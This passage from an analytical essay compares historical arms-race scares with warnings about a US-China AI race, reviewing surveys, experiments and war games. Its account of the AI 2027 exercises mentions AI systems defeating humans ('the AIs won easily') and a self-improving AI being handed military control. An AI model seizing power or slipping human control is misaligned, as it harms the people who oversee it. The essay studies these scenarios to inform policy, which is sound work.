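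By then the alarm had already affected policy. After Sputnik, the United States expanded its missile programmes and arranged to base medium-range missiles in Italy and Turkey. Kennedy then sped up the deployment of new missiles, and America eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball found that the number stayed so high after officials knew there was no missile gap more because of bargaining with Congress and the armed services than because of any calculation of what the country needed.

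The Soviets reacted as well. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach America from Soviet territory. After that crisis the Soviet Union began a huge build-up, and by the early 1970s it had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054. The missile gap that Americans had wrongly feared in 1960 now existed. The American build-up probably contributed to the Soviet one, although Soviet leaders might have wanted parity anyway.

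Historians now agree that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour in 1960. They disagree about how far Kennedy believed in one and how much blame Khrushchev deserves for the scare. Khrushchev bluffed to make his weak country look strong, and the United States, which was richer, responded by building more missiles than the Soviet Union could match for years.

### The nuclear fears of 1983

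In 1983 both sides were afraid. In 1981 Soviet leaders had ordered their spies to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The leaders worried about the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to base in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and about the missile defences that President Reagan announced in March. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

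NATO was not planning an attack when it held its Able Archer exercise in 1983, but how seriously Moscow feared one is still disputed. In 1984 American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders didn't see a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed after reviewing the evidence, saying the United States might have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger". Nate Jones takes a similar view in *Able Archer 83* (2016). Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet and East European records show no panic over the exercise.

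Ordinary Americans were also frightened. On 20 November, about 100 million of them watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. A month later, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists published calculations in the journal *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". The attacking country's own people might then starve even if nobody retaliated. A Soviet scientist, Vladimir Aleksandrov, got similar results with his own climate model, so Soviet leaders didn't have to rely on Americans for the warning. Scientists still haven't settled the question, as later models in the 1980s predicted milder cooling, while some more recent ones again suggest that even a limited nuclear war could cause famine.

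Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". In November he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that America should tell them nobody intended one, and in January 1984 he gave a softer speech about the two countries' common interests. The immediate results were poor. The Soviets had walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November, when the Pershings arrived. But in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them and let each other's inspectors watch.

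In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer argues that the scares of 1983 led Reagan to seek better relations more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Other historians point out that Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons and had begun seeking talks earlier in 1983, and that his change of tone achieved little until Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev had his own reasons to want an agreement, including a weak economy and, later, the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The fears of 1983 probably made Reagan more willing to make an agreement, but without Gorbachev there might not have been one.

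### When alarm led to restraint

The 1983 case seems to differ from the others in whether the frightened government thought an arms buildup could make it safe and whether its rival wanted an agreement.

| Case | Could more weapons bring safety? | Did the rival want a deal? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Largely, in British eyes | Only for a promise of neutrality | More battleships |
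| 1930s | Partly | No | Late rearmament and concessions |
| German bomb | The Allies thought so | No, it was at war | The atomic bomb |
| Control after 1945 | For America, for a while | Not on terms America would accept | An arms race |
| Missile gap | Americans thought so | Not on missiles | More missiles |
| 1983 | Not fully | Yes, from 1985 | Thousands of missiles destroyed |

In 1909, Britain could respond to fear of the German navy by building more battleships. By 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, and another thousand would not have protected either from the nuclear war depicted in *The Day After*. Reagan hoped that missile defence might, but it was decades away at best. The Cuban missile crisis fits the same pattern. It frightened both governments, and in 1963 they set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in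 the atmosphere.

Warnings about nuclear weapons were more effective in 1983 than in 1945. In 1945 only America had the weapons and the Soviet Union badly wanted them, but by 1983 each could destroy the other. If this explains the difference, warnings about losing control of AI might work best once America and China both have dangerous AI and have both had a bad scare, which may be too late. They could work sooner if each government's own scientists convinced it that the danger didn't depend on who was ahead.

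False alarms about rivals were also hard to correct. It took three years to show that the Admiralty's forecast was wrong, and by then Britain had ordered the ships. Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap in 1961, about four years after Sputnik, but the United States built its Minuteman missiles anyway. An AI lead is harder to observe than a missile, and a new model can make an estimate obsolete within months. To avoid similar mistakes, governments would have to look for bottlenecks as well as capacity, and keep checking whether a programme still serves its original purpose.

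These cases don't establish a law of history. Two yes-or-no conditions can combine in four ways and four conditions in 16, which is far too many for six cases to test. The leaders' personalities, or whether the rival was a dictatorship at war, could also explain the pattern in the table. Historians also study scares because they were dramatic or because the fear proved false. Accurate warnings that led to sensible precautions attract less attention, so we can't judge how often alarms are exaggerated from the several famous ones that were.

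Survivorship also biases the record. If a scare had ended in full nuclear war, few historians would have been left to write about it, so cases from the nuclear age make alarm look safer than it may have been.

Comparisons between AI and earlier weapons focus mostly on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, and notes that critics often reject proposals based on the analogy because the two technologies differ so much. Unlike missiles, AI systems can copy themselves and have civilian buyers such as hospitals. The review still finds historical analogies useful for developing policy. They are probably most useful for showing how officials form beliefs about a rival, because the people who interpret intelligence have changed less than the weapons have.

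## What surveys, experiments and war games show

Historians can rarely tell whether a warning changed a leader's mind or only matched what the leader already believed. Researchers can test warnings more directly on ordinary people, by showing a warning to a random group and comparing their answers with everyone else's. In war games, players act as officials in an invented crisis.

### The arms race experiment

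Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several messages about an AI arms race on 2,000 Americans, whom the polling company YouGov had matched to the adult population. The results are in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report. According to GovAI (2019), they registered their analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

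All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A quarter read nothing else, and the rest also read one of three messages.

- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior American official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
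- **War risks:** The two countries may race to deploy military AI that they don't fully understand or can't control. This could cause catastrophic accidents, such as rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** The message opens with the same paragraph about accidents but ends with Stephen Hawking, who warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and adds that people could also use it for good.

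People then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. The table gives the answers from GovAI's *Appendix B*.

| Extra message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
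|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the message about war risks had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This seems to be the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. On average, people who read this message still mildly favoured more investment.

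The nationalist message is a warning about the rival, and it didn't make people more supportive of military AI. But everyone in the experiment had read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe had no comparison group that read nothing about a race. People may also have heard the nationalist argument many times already, in which case one more paragraph would change little.

Even the result for war risks is uncertain. The common humanity message contained the same paragraph about accidents and had no effect, so that paragraph can't fully explain the result. Musk's mention of a world war may have frightened people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have calmed them. The result could also be due to chance, because three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and at least one would pass the usual 5% test about a quarter of the time even if no message had any effect.

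### Imagined rivals and imagined crises

Opinion moved much further when Gallup asked Americans to suppose that a rival was already building AI-enabled weapons. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% supported developing such weapons and 48% opposed it, but support rose to 53% if another country was developing them.

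Gallup's respondents had to accept the threat as given, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's readers could decide that the leaked memo was exaggerated. The difference suggests that a warning about a rival has a large effect only on people who believe it. The two surveys also asked about different policies seven years apart, so the comparison is rough.

A few amateur experiments have asked people to imagine a crisis over AGI. One involved 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half imagined being the American president. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI had begun rapidly improving itself and that China would soon give it control of its military. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38% of those who read this scenario authorised it.

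Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between America and China over the next century. People who had imagined the crisis gave estimates five to nine percentage points higher than the others did. For example, they gave a robust joint pause in AI development a 19% chance, while the others gave it 13%. This might mean thinking about a crisis makes cooperation seem more necessary. But 38% of half the group is only about eight people, readers of LessWrong know far more about AI than most voters, and expecting cooperation is different from supporting it.

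Two similar experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans from outside the forum, found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. In the one that used the crisis, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, yet the two groups held similar views on cooperation. These percentages are very rough because the samples were so small. If they held up in a larger sample, they would mean that someone can sincerely favour a joint project with China and still order an attack when an emergency seems to leave no time to cooperate.

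Fear of AI doesn't always make people want less of it, either. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that some people may regard dangerous AI as something their own country needs. This fits the earlier worry that warnings about the technology also advertise its power. But the finding is only a correlation, and nobody in the survey read a warning. The strongest predictor of support was thinking that AI was beneficial, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive.

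No comparable published experiment seems to have tested how American warnings affect Chinese citizens, or how any warning affects serving officials. Ordinary surveys suggest that Chinese people favour both AI and its regulation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities found that 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 35% supported one, and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States. However, Chinese respondents may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they oppose government control, and none of these questions was about the United States.

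### Wanting to lead and wanting strict rules

Americans have answered similar questions about AI leadership quite differently depending on the wording. The table compares RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

| Survey | Question | Answers |
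|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the United States leads the world in AI? | 72% gave 6 or more, including 37% who gave 10 |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How concerned would you be, from 0 to 10, if China became the world leader? | 72% gave 6 or more, including 38% who gave 10 |
| American Compass, May 2026 | How important is it to win the AI race with China? | 50% very or somewhat important, 25% "AI is not a race" |
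| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the United States is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |

In Pew's survey, 77% thought leadership was at least somewhat important, but only half of American Compass's sample said this about winning the race. (American Compass's summary gives 54%, but the figures in its chart add up to 50%.) A likely reason for the gap is that American Compass let people answer that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress. Without that option, people who hold this view still have to rate how important it is to lead or win.

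RAND overstates its results when it answers with a "resounding yes" the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest their country must win, because it didn't ask what they would give up to win. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important but weren't more worried about Chinese leadership. It concludes that the worry has more to do with China than with AI. If so, teaching people about AI may do little to change it.

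In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. But a Change Research survey in March 2025 also found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress. Swartz gives neither the exact questions nor the percentages, so readers can't tell how close the result was or whether the wording favoured one side.

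These views don't have to conflict, since someone can think it very important to lead and slightly more important to be safe. Many people don't see the two goals as rivals. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the correlation between supporting military investment and supporting cooperation was only −0.05, so knowing a person's view on one told you almost nothing about their view on the other. Among people who had read about the risk of war, the correlation was −0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, so that message may have made people slightly more likely to see the goals as conflicting.

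Some voters may also think the United States has no lead to lose. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12% think the United States is, although American models are probably six to nine months ahead. Others may doubt that safety rules would slow American companies much. Voters who would trade the lead for stricter rules probably don't expect a Chinese lead to bring permanent subjugation, because very few people would accept that in exchange for better regulation. Most Americans seem to want the United States to win, but not to believe that losing would be that bad.

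In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 American voters and 118 AI experts to judge the likelihood and harm of 18 dangers that advanced AI might create within a decade or two (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). One was that an arms race between America and China would lead to fighting between their armed forces. Another was that a country would gain a strategic advantage in AI and shift the balance of power towards authoritarianism. Across the 18 dangers, voters thought disaster was more likely and would do more harm than experts did. They also wanted slower AI development.

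In a follow-up to the question about authoritarianism, voters were asked how much impact "losing an AI race" might have on society, so they had to accept that there was a race to answer. Those who thought the geopolitical dangers were likely also tended to think that catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were likely. Warnings about the rival and warnings about the technology may therefore appeal to many of the same people.

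GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that Americans put the chance of a conflict between major countries within ten years at 60% on average. The question counted economic and cyber conflicts as well as military ones, so this doesn't mean that most people expected a shooting war.

### War games with a rival near AGI

A president facing a Chinese AGI would probably hear first from a small group of senior officials. In RAND's Day After exercises, players act as that group, the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and have two hours to recommend how the United States should respond to an alarming development in AI. Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders among the players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119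 people, some of them senior officials, took part in ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus.

The most relevant result comes from a different scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to respond to an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

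This is some of the best evidence that believing a lead would be decisive makes people with relevant experience more willing to take drastic action. But "more aggressive" could mean anything from emergency spending to sabotage. The players also held their beliefs before the game began, so a hawkish outlook might explain both a player's belief in a first-mover advantage and their preference for a tough response. In that case, persuading a more cautious colleague that the lead was decisive might not change their advice.

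Intelligence Rising, a board game that researchers began developing in 2018, lets players control both sides. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes games lasting four or five hours, in which four teams usually play leading AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports interviews with the game's three senior facilitators about what they learned from 43 games. They thought that races destabilised the game's world and that international cooperation was crucial.

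However, the designers wanted the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the facilitators were relying on their own experience of games they had run. If the rules make racing dangerous, players will repeatedly find that it is. Luck also affects the outcome. In one player's account of an AI race game, the American side answered a limited Chinese attack with a larger nuclear one, and China's coalition gained a decisive strategic advantage anyway. A roll of a ten-sided die then determined that China's AI was safe, and China used it to establish communist rule over the world.

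The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing its scenario *AI 2027*. A participant in two of its more recent games says the outcomes depended heavily on what the organisers told the players to believe. In one game, the American government was competent and very worried about losing control of AI. It negotiated an international pause, and humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the competent and worried one instead, and it also considered American dominance unacceptable. The AIs won easily, and the participant thought this was because China had much less leverage than the United States.

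Two games prove very little, and the organisers also varied the AI's goals at random. But the games raise the question of what a worried government could do, which surveys can't answer. If a warning convinces only the weaker country's leaders, they might be frightened but unable to arrange a pause, and sabotage might then look more attractive.

According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Jake Sullivan organised a simulation in the White House Situation Room in 2022 that covered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI. The results are classified. CNAS (2026) recommended in August that Washington rehearse ways of blocking a Chinese AGI project, including the point at which it might intervene. Such an exercise could expose a bad plan before anyone used it. But if Chinese officials heard about the exercise, they might conclude that Washington was preparing an attack,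 as some Soviet officials may have concluded about NATO during its 1983 exercise.

### From a two-hour game to a real crisis

In a game, the organisers can tell the players that China has built an AGI, and the players can take it as fact. A real president would have to decide whether to believe it, using imperfect intelligence and perhaps after several false alarms. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials' disbelief in superintelligence may make an attack less likely, but most of these games remove that disbelief before play begins. The games may therefore overstate how willing leaders would be to act.

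Other differences between games and real crises could make players either more or less cautious than real leaders. Nobody in a game loses a city or an election, so players may take risks out of curiosity. They may also behave cautiously because colleagues are watching. Real leaders also have more time in some crises. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba six days after he learned of the missiles. Most of his advisers leaned towards air strikes on the first day, and an exercise that stopped after two hours might well have ended with bombing. But in a rapid intelligence explosion, a president might feel unable to wait six days.

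Polls are even less direct evidence of what a government would decide. Voters can make it easier or harder for a politician to support a slowdown, but a handful of people with secret information would decide whether to sabotage a Chinese data centre. Pew's respondents didn't have that information, and had no reason to spend more than a few seconds on each question.

RAND could test whether warnings make groups more aggressive by varying the briefing at random. Half the groups would hear that the first AGI would bring lasting dominance, and half that the other side would catch up within nine months. If the first groups chose aggressive responses more often, the warning would be the likely reason. If 30% of groups acted aggressively after the milder briefing and 60% after the alarming one, RAND would need about 42 groups of each kind, or 84 in all, playing the same scenario to have an 80% chance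 of detecting the difference. It has run 52 games so far, spread over nine scenarios.
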